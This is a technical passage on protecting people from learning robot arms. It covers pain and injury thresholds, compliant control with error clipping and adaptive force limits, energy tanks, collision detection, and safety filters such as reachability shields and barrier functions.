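The pig-tissue experiments support a lower speed when a hand could get trapped. In the drop tests, clamped claws were often cut at 0.25 metres per second and above. To check whether slower contact was safe, Kirschner and colleagues had a robot press two objects into clamped pig claws, a screwdriver at 0.1 metres per second and the edge of a circuit board at 0.2. The 16 screwdriver contacts and 13 circuit-board contacts left dents but no cuts. With so few trials, the true rate of cuts could still be as high as about one in six for the screwdriver and one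 in five for the board.

Hands that are free to move fare better. In the 2024 pendulum tests by Kirschner and colleagues, the wedge and the sheet caused no cuts in impacts below 0.5 metres per second. At those speeds, the edge caused no cuts when the simulated human arm weighed 2.6 kilograms, but it cut the skin in 17% of impacts when the arm weighed 6.4 kilograms. A heavier arm recoils less, so more of the energy goes into the skin.

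All of those impacts were perpendicular to the skin, whereas many real collisions are glancing, with the object sliding along the skin as it hits. In *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested this shearing contact by swinging a weighted pendulum at pig claws and feet at angles of 45 and 70 degrees and speeds of 1 to 2 metres per second. The 1,080 impacts caused 107 cuts, 50 abrasions and 7 tendon injuries. Injuries worse than a dent occurred in 11% of impacts at 45 degrees and 19% at 70 degrees, which is closer to perpendicular.

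From these results they derived shearing limits of 0.78 joules for an edge, 1.10 for a sheet and 2.68 for a wedge. The perpendicular limits in *A General Safety Framework*, which come from the earlier pendulum tests, are 0.375, 0.9 and 2.0 joules for the same shapes. They report that shearing contact allows more than twice the energy of a perpendicular hit, but against these figures that is true only for the edge. The shearing limit is only about a fifth higher for the sheet and a third higher for the wedge. Since the angle at which a robot will hit someone is rarely certain, the perpendicular limits are the ones to use.

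Even the 0.78-joule limit for a glancing edge may be too high. The lightest pendulum with that attachment weighed 1.43 kilograms and carried 0.72 joules at the slowest speed, so the researchers tested almost nothing below that limit. A few cuts occurred even at the lowest settings, and the researchers call for gentler tests. They also set each limit near the 5th percentile of the energies that caused injury, so some injuries remain possible below it.

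### Is pain the right criterion?

ISO/TS 15066 rules out even slight injuries and uses the onset of pain as its threshold. The main objection is that this makes robots needlessly slow. Behrens and colleagues cite early evidence that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the limits for pain. In the spring model, force rises in proportion to speed, so tripling the force limit would let the bracket arm approach a hand at almost 1.5 metres per second instead of 0.49. Han, Park and colleagues (2022) also consider limits based on the onset of pain overly conservative. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, they also measured the most pain that volunteers could bear, as a possible alternative basis for limits.

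The argument for keeping the pain criterion is that it should leave a margin before injury. Nobody checked this for years, until researchers struck 22 volunteers with a pendulum at four places on the hand and arm, increasing the intensity over several weeks until a bruise or swelling appeared. They estimated the level at which a quarter of people would suffer these injuries and compared it with the existing pain limits. The limits gave suitable protection overall, but not at every site. The margin therefore exists at most sites but is smaller than a factor of three would suggest, at least for people who bruise easily.

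The insurers at DGUV allow a risk assessment to use either the onset of pain or the onset of injury as its criterion, depending on the risk of collision. Accepting a bruise is reasonable if the collision almost never happens, but a robot that is still exploring can't easily meet that condition, because nobody yet knows how often it will hit someone. It may also hit the same worker several times in a shift, and the volunteer studies weren't designed to test months of repeated contact. The onset of pain is therefore the better criterion for blunt contact with such a robot.

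Pain-based limits are not strict enough for sharp objects. *A General Safety Framework* points out that the standard's limits for clamping are too high to prevent skin damage from sharp edges. The pig-tissue limits address this, but dead tissue can't feel pain and doesn't bruise as living tissue does. As a result, the framework oddly allows a wedge to strike a free hand with 2.0 joules, four times the limit for a blunt surface. Such a strike might not break the skin, but it would probably hurt a good deal. Until someone tests these shapes on living people, a cautious designer would apply whichever limit is lower.

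### Whom the limits leave out

The volunteers were healthy. Behrens and colleagues accepted people aged 16 to 67 and excluded anyone with a medical condition that might cause complications or distort the results. The Korean studies covered a narrower range of people. Han and colleagues tested 40 men in their twenties, excluded people with conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure or asthma, and asked the men to sleep for at least six hours beforehand. The 37 men in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds* were aged 19 to 32.

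None of these studies tested young children or frail older people. Their skin and bones may fail at lower forces, and a small child's head may be level with a gripper that reaches only an adult's waist. A limit set for trained factory workers therefore can't simply be applied to a robot in a home, a shop or a care ward. A later section discusses how far the standards apply in such places.

Even for a healthy worker, the limits cover only particular points on the body. Behrens and colleagues warn that sensitivity can vary a lot within a small area, so a limit measured at one point may not apply a few centimetres away.

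### How learning can invalidate a measured limit

A force measurement applies to one robot moving at one speed, in one posture and with one tool. A learning robot can change its speed and posture by itself, and sometimes its tool or the way it holds an object.

Suppose engineers approve the bracket arm for blunt contact with a hand when its effective mass is 3 kilograms. At that mass, the energy limit allows a speed of 0.57 metres per second. The policy later learns to reach from a different angle, which saves time but raises the effective mass to 6 kilograms. At the same speed, the arm then carries twice the permitted energy, and a speed monitor would not detect the change.

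Measuring contact forces again after every policy update is impractical. Kirschner and colleagues estimated that testing three contact points for two body parts takes about 5.2 hours. A robot arm that practises one handover a minute would attempt more than 300 in that time, and its policy could change throughout.

One option is to cap the energy. Software can calculate the arm's effective mass and speed at every control step and slow the arm whenever the energy gets too high, whatever the policy has learned. A later section describes safety filters that do this. Setting the cap still requires knowing what the robot is holding and which way the object points. If the policy learns to grip a bracket so that a corner sticks out towards the worker, the limit for a trapped hand falls from 0.49 joules to 0.02, and the arm's joint sensors can't detect the difference.

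## Compliant control: limiting how hard a learning robot can push

A force limit in the fast motor controller stays in place no matter how the policy changes. With a few additions, the spring-like behaviour of impedance control can limit how hard an arm presses on a trapped hand, but it does much less to soften the initial impact.

### The arm as a spring and damper

Let e be the distance from the gripper to its target. Leaving out the terms that cancel gravity and similar effects, the controller commands the force

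F = k_p e + k_d ė

where k_p is the stiffness in newtons per metre, ė is the rate at which e changes, and k_d is the damping. The first term pulls the gripper towards the target like a stretched spring. The second resists rapid changes, so that the gripper settles instead of swinging back and forth. For an effective mass m, a damping of 2√(m k_p) is just enough to prevent overshoot.

If a hand blocks the gripper, the gripper stops, ė falls to zero and a steady force of k_p e remains. In the earlier example, the target is 10 centimetres behind the worker's palm. At a stiffness of 3,000 newtons per metre, the arm presses with 300 newtons, twice the 150 that Behrens and Pliske recommend as the limit for clamping the back of a hand. In *Stiffness Copilot* (2026), a system that adjusts an arm's stiffness while a person steers it remotely, the softest setting is 300 newtons per metre, which would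 reduce the force to 30 newtons.

But a soft spring can pull hard if it stretches far enough. The soft arm also reaches 150 newtons when the target is 50 centimetres from the hand. *SHaRe-RL* (Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to methods that rely on low stiffness alone, because a policy can always set a distant target.

Low stiffness also makes the arm less accurate. If joint friction amounts to 3 newtons at the gripper, an arm with a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre can stall 10 millimetres short of its target, while one with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre stalls within 1.5 millimetres.

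In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal argue that an arm's effective stiffness comes from the policy and the controller together. For example, a policy might respond to a blocked gripper by moving the target position another centimetre ahead at each of its 10 steps per second. With a controller stiffness of 300 newtons per metre, the force would grow by 30 newtons every second and reach 150 after five, so the nominally soft arm would press as hard as a stiff one.

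### Clipping the distance to the target

Robot-learning systems still use a remedy that originated in SERL, the 2024 software package. The controller checks 1,000 times a second whether the target is more than a set distance Δ from the gripper. If it is, the controller acts as if the target were exactly Δ away. Luo and Xu explain in *SERL Franka Controllers*, the released code, that the stiffness can then be high enough for accuracy without causing excess force in contact.

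With the error held to Δ, Luo and colleagues bound the force from the spring and damper at

k_p Δ + 2 k_d Δ f

where f is the control frequency. The second term assumes the worst possible change in the error, from Δ on one side of the gripper to Δ on the other within a single control step.

With illustrative values of k_p = 2,000 newtons per metre, k_d = 89 newton-seconds per metre, Δ = 5 millimetres and f = 1,000 steps per second, the spring term is 10 newtons and the damping term is 890 newtons.

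A trapped hand would feel the 10 newtons for as long as the arm kept pressing, but the 890 newtons would last only a millisecond and would require the error to change at 10 metres per second. A policy could cause such a jump by suddenly sending a target on the opposite side of the gripper, which is a good reason to smooth the targets first, as SERL does.

HIL-SERL, the successor system that Luo and colleagues used for motherboard assembly, avoids the problem in another way. According to *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026), the system's damping depends on the gripper's measured speed, not on the error. Such damping can only resist motion, so it adds no force to a hand that is pinned still. But it does make the arm harder to push away. Someone pushing the gripper back at 0.5 metres per second has to overcome about 45 newtons of damping as well as the 10 newtons from the spring.

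Ten newtons is far below the force limit for a clamped hand, but a corner can concentrate that force on a small area. Behrens and Pliske recommend a pressure limit of 170 newtons per square centimetre, which 10 newtons exceeds on any contact area smaller than about 6 square millimetres.

Luo and colleagues considered two alternatives to clipping. The first is to restrict the policy to small actions, but delicate parts such as circuit-board pins may need a Δ of a few micrometres, and a policy that moved in steps that small would take far too long to learn. The second is to rely on a force sensor, but Luo and colleagues regard these sensors as noisy and hard to calibrate.

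#### What clipping does to speed

The reason to clip in the fast layer is that it should hardly restrict free motion. One policy action lasts 100 control steps, so a target that stays 5 millimetres ahead of the gripper at every step can move it half a metre. That would be 5 metres per second, about ten times the speed at which a 4-kilogram arm reaches the 0.49-joule energy limit for a hand. By this reasoning, clipping limits how hard the arm presses but not the energy of an impact. Even an unresisted push of only 10 newtons brings the arm to that energy limit after 4.9 centimetres.

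The damping can greatly slow the arm. If it acts on measured speed, the arm stops accelerating once k_d v equals k_p Δ, which happens at 0.11 metres per second with the values above. Johannsmeier and Narang saw this kind of lag when they made a Franka arm follow a moving target. Along one axis, HIL-SERL's controller trailed the target by 100 millimetres on average, compared with 25 millimetres for a controller of the same form without clipping.

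Clipping did soften contact in a second test, in which the arm moved towards a hard surface until a check, made 10 times a second, found a force above 10 newtons. The force reached 28 newtons with clipping and 47 without it. Johannsmeier and Narang's own controller, which limits the speed, acceleration and jerk of the target before the spring pulls the arm towards it, did better on both tests, with a lag of 17 millimetres and a force of 23 newtons. However, they don't guarantee a maximum force, and the test ended too soon after contact to show how hard the arm would press on a trapped hand.

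The low speed is a side effect of the chosen gains, so designers should not rely on it as a safeguard. For the arm to reach 0.49 metres per second, they would have to raise Δ to about 22 millimetres, which would also raise the steady push to 44 newtons. For fast tasks, such as whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, HIL-SERL's policy commands forces directly instead of using this controller, so clipping the position error has no effect.

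### A limit that shrinks on contact

SHaRe-RL avoids the compromise between speed and force by using a high limit in free space and a low one in contact. It does rely on a force sensor, which in its experiments is built into the robot's wrist. If the sensor measures a force F, the controller may command at most

α(F) × F_max, with α(F) = α_min + (1 − α_min) e^(−F/θ)

F_max is the force limit in free space, which was 30 newtons in the experiments. The factor α is 1 when nothing touches the gripper and falls towards α_min as the measured force grows. The constant θ sets how quickly α falls.

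Suppose the gripper presses on something rigid and the policy always asks for as much force as it can get. The force at one step then determines the force at the next:

F_next = α(F) × F_max

If the force settles, it settles at a fixed point, the value F\* for which F\* = α(F\*) × F_max. In SHaRe-RL the designer chooses F\*, here 5 newtons, and solves for θ.

The force settles at F\* only if the slope of the recurrence there has a magnitude below 1. Each step multiplies the size of a small deviation from F\* by this magnitude, |α′(F\*)| × F_max, which for this formula equals (F\* − α_min F_max)/θ. The table shows the result for two nearly equal values of α_min.

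| | α_min = 0.10 | α_min = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| θ needed for F\* = 5 N | 1.92 N | 1.70 N |
| Slope at the fixed point | 1.04, unstable | 0.82, stable |
| Limit at the first five steps | 30, 3.0, 8.7, 3.3, 7.9 N | 30, 3.6, 6.8, 4.1, 6.0 N |
| Long-run behaviour | Alternates between about 3.9 and 6.6 N | Settles at 5 N |

The threshold is about 0.104. This much instability would be a nuisance but pose little danger to a hand, because the force stays within a few newtons of the target and the commanded force can never exceed 30 newtons. Rapidly alternating forces could still damage a delicate part or disrupt the robot's learning.

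The recurrence assumes that each commanded force appears at the sensor one step later, but a real robot responds more slowly. Stranghöner and colleagues commanded 20 newtons against a rigid stop, with the limit set so that the force would settle at 5 newtons. Over 20 trials, the force came within 1 newton of that target after 0.303 seconds on average, then stayed there with a standard deviation of 0.37 newtons. This is good evidence that the method limits sustained pressing, and that it does so within the half-second that counts as transient contact.

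Stranghöner and colleagues also conclude that the limits mitigate impact energy, but this is harder to accept because the first force peak is long over by the time the limit has settled. In free space the controller can push with 30 newtons, enough to give an arm 0.49 joules of kinetic energy in less than 2 centimetres if nothing slows it. The impact energy depends on the speed the policy is allowed to command, so that speed needs its own limit.

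#### The connector experiment

In the main experiment, a UR3e, a small industrial arm, was trained to insert electrical connectors with a clearance of 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres. Each method started from 20 human demonstrations and trained for three hours, with an operator correcting mistakes. SHaRe-RL succeeded in all of its test insertions, taking 3.5 seconds each, while HIL-SERL succeeded in 65% and took 7.4 seconds. A human expert operating the robot took 4.5 seconds.

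Force limits probably don't explain most of that gap, because SHaRe-RL also divides the task into scripted stages and learns only the final alignment, whereas HIL-SERL had to learn the whole insertion. The human demonstrations allow a more direct comparison. With the adaptive limit, operators completed every insertion, taking 4.5 seconds on average. With HIL-SERL's clipping, they completed 90% in 5.2 seconds and ran out of time on the rest. This fits the calculation above, in which a clip tight enough for gentle contact also slows the arm.

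The evidence is thin. Each method had only two training runs, with different random seeds, and 20 test insertions at the end. Twenty successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in seven. The tests also involved only connectors and a rigid stop, so they show that the force stays low against hard objects but not how the arm behaves when it makes contact with a moving person.

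#### Where on the arm the limit applies

Both clipping and the adaptive limit control the force at the gripper. A wrist sensor can't detect a collision between the robot's forearm and a person, so the adaptive limit would stay at 30 newtons during such a collision. Leverage can also make the force on the person greater than the force at the gripper. A push of 10 newtons at a gripper 60 centimetres from a joint corresponds to a torque of 6 newton-metres, and the same torque can squeeze a finger caught 15 centimetres from that joint with 40 newtons.

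SHaRe-RL applies its force limit separately along each axis. If the arm presses with 5 newtons along each of the three axes, the total force is 8.7 newtons. The difference matters little at forces this low, but if a designer sets the limit for each axis close to a human contact limit, the combined force could exceed it.

In *Contact Harness* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a general-purpose AI model, GPT-6 Astra, controls a robot arm without any training on the task. Each decision takes seconds, but contact can change within tens of milliseconds, so a fast layer splits every commanded motion into small increments. It discards any increment that would add load along an axis where the force already exceeds a soft limit. Across 15 types of connector, the median peak force ranged from 15 to 24 newtons.

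These are medians, so half of the trials peaked higher. The AI model can also adjust the soft limit, using a low value while it searches for the socket and a higher one to push the plug home. That makes sense for inserting plugs, but around people the arm would also need a fixed upper limit that the model can't change.

### Letting the robot learn its own stiffness

Some systems let the policy choose the stiffness as well as the target, so the arm can be soft while it searches for a hole and stiff while it pushes a part in. Designers usually restrict that choice. In *Impedance Adaptation by Reinforcement Learning with Contact Dynamic Movement Primitives* (2022), the stiffness for straight-line motion must stay between 20 and 2,000 and can change by less than 40 per step, so crossing the full range takes at least 50 steps. The damping is set automatically from the stiffness. *Constraint-Grounded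 Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026) has the controller enforce the permitted range and rate of change, and adds a fixed guard at 75 newtons. That is half the clamping limit for the back of a hand, but more than the 60 newtons that Behrens and Pliske propose for the abdomen.

The rate at which stiffness changes matters because stiffening a stretched spring adds energy to it. A spring stretched by 5 centimetres holds 0.38 joules at a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre and 3.75 joules at 3,000. A policy that switched from the lowest to the highest setting of *Stiffness Copilot* at that stretch would add about 3.4 joules, seven times the energy limit for a hand, without moving the target.

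#### Energy tanks

Energy tanks are a way to control such additions. The designer gives the controller a virtual account holding a certain amount of energy. Actions that add energy to the arm draw on the account, and damping can pay energy back in. When the account is empty, the controller weakens or blocks any action that would add more. This keeps the robot passive, meaning that its stored energy E never grows faster than the power p it receives from outside:

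Ė ≤ p

*Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) uses this condition with a learned policy, on the grounds that it prevents high-impact forces. The condition alone doesn't guarantee that. A 4-kilogram arm coasting at 1 metre per second satisfies it while carrying 2 joules of kinetic energy, four times the limit for a hand. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023), which combines energy tanks with reinforcement learning, describes safety and passivity as distinct concepts that people sometimes treat as equivalent.

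An energy tank doesn't prevent sustained pressing either. Once a trapped hand stops moving, the arm transfers no more energy to it, however hard the arm presses. At the hand stiffness used earlier, 75,000 newtons per metre, squeezing a hand to 150 newtons takes only 0.15 joules. Zhang and colleagues sensibly recommend combining passivity with explicit limits on force over time, including its size, rate of change and total impulse. A tank is most useful for catching a controller that keeps adding energy because of delays or changing gains, which a learned policy might well cause.

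### Soft covers and flexible joints

The first force peak comes too soon for any controller to reduce, so *Safe Robot Reflexes* (Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues) proposes reducing it through the robot's construction, with light links, soft covers and flexible drives.

In the spring model from the previous section, a bare 4-kilogram arm that hits a clamped hand with 0.49 joules produces a peak force of 271 newtons. Padding with an illustrative stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre lowers the peak to 93 newtons, because the hand and the padding act as two springs in series with a combined stiffness of about 8,800 newtons per metre. The padding has to compress by 9.3 millimetres, so a thin layer would compress fully and the hand would hit the hard link behind it. Padding on the arm also doesn't protect against a bracket corner that sticks out of the gripper.

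A flexible joint has a spring between the motor and the link. The spring lets the link yield before the motor has slowed down, so a person the robot hits feels less of the motor's inertia at first. But the spring also makes the gripper harder to position accurately, and it can store energy and release it later.

Padding also spreads the collision over a longer time. In the spring model, the force peaks after (π/2)√(m/K), where K is the stiffness, which gives 11 milliseconds for the bare arm and 33 for the padded one. This should give the robot more time to react, though later detection uses up some of it. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) found that a passive skin delays detection because it absorbs the start of the collision, so the force takes longer to reach the robot's threshold.

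### Detecting a collision and reacting to it

A robot with torque sensors in its joints can detect contact anywhere on its body, as long as the contact loads a joint. In *Collision Detection and Reaction*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2008) compared the arm's actual momentum with the momentum that its motors and gravity should have produced. A difference indicated an outside force, and the robot reacted if the resulting torque exceeded 10% of a joint's maximum. They halved this threshold by filtering out slowly changing errors in the model.

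They also tried a detector based on the torques that the planned motion should require. It works well with a stiff controller and a smooth plan, but they recommend the momentum method for soft controllers and for targets that a vision system generates as it goes. A policy that learns from camera images generates its targets this way.

#### Too late for the first peak

Haddadin and colleagues drove a 14-kilogram lightweight arm at 0.4 metres per second into a test device that imitated a human arm. They compared five responses: carrying on, stopping, two versions of going limp, and retreating. The first peak of the impact was over in less than 25 milliseconds, and none of the responses lowered it. Tests on a person's outstretched arm at 1.5 metres per second gave the same result. Hard impacts to the head last only 4 to 10 milliseconds.

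Detecting a collision and braking the arm limit a robot's reaction more than computing speed does, since a controller running 1,000 times a second completes 25 cycles in 25 milliseconds. The robot first has to distinguish the collision from noise. *Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots by Kinetostatic Analysis, Impedance Control* (2023) measured detection delays of 9 to 58 milliseconds on a parallel robot, a machine whose platform rests on several legs working together. The motors then have to overcome the arm's momentum. Stopping an effective mass of 4 kilograms from 0.5 metres per second within 10 milliseconds takes a braking force of 200 newtons at the gripper. If the person's hand were clamped, contact force would usually peak, at 11 milliseconds, before the braking was complete.

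The chest is an exception because it is soft and the trunk behind it is heavy, so the force builds up slowly. In impacts at 0.7 metres per second, the robot detected the contact within about 14 milliseconds and kept the force below about 75 newtons. According to Haddadin and colleagues, the force would have exceeded 150 newtons if the arm had kept moving.

#### Why reacting still matters

The robot's reaction is far more effective at limiting the force after the peak. In the arm and chest tests, the force fell to zero once the robot stopped or went limp. When the arm pushed against the head of a crash-test dummy at only 0.2 metres per second, the load on the neck kept growing unless the robot reacted. Vorndamme and colleagues state that most real injuries, and especially deaths, come from this later phase, which is consistent with how many people in the accident records were pinned or crushed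 by robots.

A quick release may also allow a higher working speed. *SafePR* (2025) uses limits for the hand of 280 newtons in a transient contact and 140 in a quasi-static one, and notes that some clamping could count as transient if the person can pull the trapped part away. The permitted speed would then double along with the permitted force. But the higher speed depends on the release working every time, and on classifying such clamping as transient, which the standard leaves unclear.

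Vorndamme and colleagues note that a rapid stop is the only reaction the standards define, even though it can trap someone. In the 2022 tests with soft skins, an emergency stop lowered the impact force but also locked the joints, so the arm couldn't bounce away and kept pressing on the measuring device. The clamping force stayed below 140 newtons. Still, a full halt is safe only if nobody is caught when it happens, because a trapped worker needs the arm to go limp or back off.

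The controller's stiffness affects how hard the robot presses before it backs off. *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) tested retreats after collisions and a clamping at up to 0.42 metres per second. Every retreat ended the contact within 130 milliseconds, but stiffer settings generally produced higher forces after the initial contact. The retreat path began at a point inside the object the robot had hit, and a stiffer controller first pulled the robot harder towards that point.

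Choosing the detection threshold is harder for a robot that touches things as part of its work. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) varies the threshold instead of fixing it. In a check of quasi-static contact, the measured forces averaged 98 newtons with a standard deviation of 44. The average is below the 140-newton limit, but a force one standard deviation above the average would be 142 newtons, which exceeds the limit.

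A force threshold is harder to set for a learning arm because its contacts are less predictable. If the arm presses connectors into sockets with 20 newtons, a 15-newton threshold would stop it during normal work, while a higher one would delay its response to contact with a hand. Shan and colleagues point out that a robot can't distinguish intended contact from a collision by force alone, without knowledge of the task. A designer could allow the higher threshold only within a few centimetres of the socket. But an arm that is still exploring will also bump into the bench and fixtures outside that area, and each stop uses up training time, so there will be some pressure to raise the threshold everywhere.

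## Filters that override unsafe actions during learning

A safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out. The filter can stay the same while the policy changes because its predictions don't depend on what the policy has learned. The simplest filters only keep the arm at a distance from people.

### How far away is far enough

Speed and separation monitoring means slowing or stopping the robot before a person can reach it. ISO/TS 15066 gives the distance at which the robot has to start stopping:

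S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The table shows this calculation for the bracket arm moving at 0.5 metres per second, with illustrative values of 0.1 seconds to react, 0.2 seconds to brake, and typical sensor errors.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person can move while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 m/s × 0.3 s = 0.48 m |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.05 m |
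| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.05 m |
| C | How far a hand can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | 0.10 m |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | 0.05 m |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's own position | 0.01 m |

The total is 0.74 metres, and the person's movement makes up almost two-thirds of it. Halving the robot's speed would therefore shorten the distance by only 5 centimetres, while halving its reaction and braking times would shorten it by 29.

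A handover brings the worker and the arm together, so under this rule the arm must stand still whenever the worker is close enough to take a bracket. This is safe, but it means the arm can learn little about handing things over.

### Always keeping a stop in reserve

A reachability filter replaces the fixed formula with a fresh prediction, many times a second, of every place that the person and the robot could occupy. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built what they describe as the first provably safe control of this kind for a learning arm near people. Each cycle has four steps:

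1. The filter takes the measured position of each body part and computes the space it could reach in the next moments, moving in any direction at up to a maximum speed.
2. It plans a short piece of the movement that the policy asked for and appends a braking manoeuvre that brings the arm to a full stop along the same path.
3. It computes the space the arm would sweep through during the whole plan.
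4. If the two spaces don't overlap at any time before the arm has stopped, the arm carries out the short piece. If they do, the arm runs the braking manoeuvre from the last plan that passed.

The safety proof is an induction over these cycles. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. Suppose that at some later cycle it has a verified braking manoeuvre in reserve. If the new plan passes, the arm carries out the first piece and keeps the braking manoeuvre at the end of that plan as its new reserve. If the new plan fails, the arm brakes using the old manoeuvre, which the filter has already checked against everything the person could do in that time. Either way, the arm reaches the next cycle at rest or with a verified braking manoeuvre in reserve.

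This argument doesn't depend on the policy, so it holds even for an untrained one and doesn't need repeating after an update. It guarantees only that the arm has stopped before a person touches it. Someone can still walk into the stationary arm, which Thumm and Althoff count as a safe collision. That seems fair for a blunt arm, but less so for one holding a bracket with a corner sticking out at face height.

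The filter has to run much faster than the policy. In this system the policy chose an action every 200 milliseconds and the filter ran every 4. If the arm needs 200 milliseconds to brake, a filter that checked each action only once would have to allow for the 200 milliseconds until the next check as well as the braking time, and a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 80 centimetres in those 400 milliseconds. Checking every 4 milliseconds cuts that distance to about 41 centimetres, so the arm can keep moving with a person much closer.

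Thumm and Althoff tested the filter only in simulation, with a recording of a person who walked up to a table and turned a wrench. In one experiment, the arm had to reach random positions. It dangerously hit the person in about 20% of episodes without the filter and in none with it. About 10% of the filtered episodes ended with the recorded person walking into the stationary arm. Real people would probably do this less often because, unlike a recording, they can step aside.

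### Allowing contact but limiting its energy

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* extends this filter to let the arm touch people gently. The new filter, SARA shield, keeps the plan-and-brake cycle, but a plan in which the arm could touch a body part can now pass if the arm's kinetic energy would be below the contact limit for that body part.

Those limits, described in an earlier section, can be far lower for a trapped hand than for a free one. SARA shield therefore works out which kind of contact is possible. It assumes clamping unless it can rule it out, which it can do on several grounds:

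- The body part can't reach the bench, a wall or a second part of the arm.
- The gap between the two surfaces is wider than the body part.
- The arm is moving away from the other surface. The filter checks this for the whole arm segment, because its nearest point can move away from the bench while another part swings towards it.

Two stacked hands could get stuck in a gap too wide to trap one, so the filter adds their thicknesses together. It assumes 95th-percentile body sizes, so someone has to tell the system if a larger person works beside the arm.

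#### How much work the robot still gets done

To measure how much this protection reduces a robot's progress, the researchers recorded six people doing five tasks at a bench, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes each. The robot stood still during the recordings. They then replayed the 30 recordings in simulation while a virtual arm moved back and forth between two points, and measured how far the arm got along its path compared with one that had no filter.

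| Rule, with a blunt tool | Progress compared with no filter |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never move faster than 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last possible moment before contact | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

Most of the gain over separation rules comes from allowing contact, and distinguishing free contact from clamping adds ten percentage points. People might move differently beside a working robot, so the researchers also ran a real arm next to a user who did the same tasks. The arm made 93.7% of the progress it would make without a filter, against 55.9% under the rule that stops at the last moment, which suggests that the simulation was fairly accurate.

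With sharp tools, the simulated figure hardly changed, at 92.5%. But it depends on the framework's own limits for sharp objects hitting a free hand, and the more cautious limits discussed earlier would slow the arm.

In all of these trials, the arm followed a preset path and was not learning. An exploring policy moves the arm to unusual positions at unusual speeds, so it would probably trigger the filter more often. The 92.6% figure therefore shows the filter's effect on a robot that can already do its task.

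#### Force tests and assumptions

The researchers also tested whether the arm stayed within the limits by having it strike a device that imitates a clamped body part. They used four tool shapes and settings for five body parts, with five impacts for each combination. None of the 100 impacts exceeded its force limit. They entered the body part's position manually, so the results support the energy calculation but don't show that a camera would find the hand in time.

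In the free-contact tests, the arm hit pendulums weighing 1.1 to 6.1 kilograms, and the height of each swing showed how much energy the pendulum had received. That energy was always below the limit. This is weaker evidence, because a pendulum doesn't necessarily take up all of the arm's energy. The arm had an effective mass of 4.3 kilograms, so even in a perfectly elastic collision, it would transfer only about two-thirds of its energy to the lightest pendulum.

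The formal guarantee holds only if the system measures the person's position with a known maximum error and delay, the arm follows its planned path within a known tolerance, and no body part approaches the robot faster than 1.6 metres per second. That is a brisk walking pace, and a hand can exceed it in a quick grab. Thumm and Althoff assumed 2 metres per second in 2022, citing the same standard.

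SARA shield also assumes that people don't make a collision harder by moving into the arm. It allows for a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second when it predicts where the hand could be, but not when it calculates how hard the contact would be. The energy limit for contact with a hand lets a 4-kilogram arm move at up to 0.49 metres per second. If a free hand moving at 1.6 metres per second met an arm coming towards it at that limit, the energy based on their relative speed would be about 18 times the permitted amount. Most methods that limit contact energy make the same assumption, which is probably the one a hurried worker is most likely to break.

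### Slowing down smoothly with a barrier function

A control barrier function slows the arm gradually as it gets closer to a person, whereas a reachability filter either passes a plan or rejects it. The designer defines a quantity h that is positive when the situation is safe and zero at the edge of danger. For the bracket arm, h could be the distance to the worker minus a minimum of 0.2 metres.

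To keep h from becoming negative, the filter limits how quickly it can fall:

ḣ ≥ −αh

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The less room is left, the more slowly the arm may use it up. To see why this is enough, multiply h by e^(αt) and differentiate. The result is (ḣ + αh)e^(αt), which the condition keeps at zero or above, so h·e^(αt) can never fall below its starting value h(0). Therefore

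h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt)

If h starts out positive, it stays positive.

Suppose α is 2 per second and the gap is 0.5 metres. Then h is 0.3 metres, and the gap may shrink by at most 0.6 metres per second. If the worker is standing still, the arm can approach at up to that speed. At a gap of 0.3 metres the cap is 0.2 metres per second, and at 0.2 metres the arm may not approach at all. If the worker walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second while the gap is 0.5 metres, the arm has to retreat at 1 metre per second or faster.

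#### Changing the action as little as possible

The barrier condition only rules actions out. To choose a replacement, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every control step:

minimise ‖u − u_π‖² subject to ḣ(u) ≥ −αh

Here u_π is the action the policy proposed and u is the action the robot will carry out. This is a quadratic program, meaning it minimises a quadratic quantity under linear constraints, and a computer can solve it quickly enough for a motor controller. If the proposed action already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

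For an arm that accepts velocity commands, the answer is easy to work out by hand. Let n be the direction from the gripper to the worker and v the worker's velocity. The gap changes at a rate of n·(v − u), so the condition becomes

n·u ≤ αh + n·v

The filter reduces the arm's speed towards the worker and leaves the rest of the motion unchanged. If the policy outputs a velocity of 0.9 metres per second towards a stationary worker and 0.3 sideways, the arm in the example moves at 0.6 towards the worker and 0.3 sideways.

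*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) lists three premises behind the guarantee: the function h must satisfy the barrier condition within the robot's real limits, the program must have a solution at every step, and the region it protects must contain no failures. A worker who approaches quickly can make the second premise fail. If the arm can retreat at no more than 0.5 metres per second and a worker walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, no action satisfies the condition once the worker is less than 0.75 metres away.

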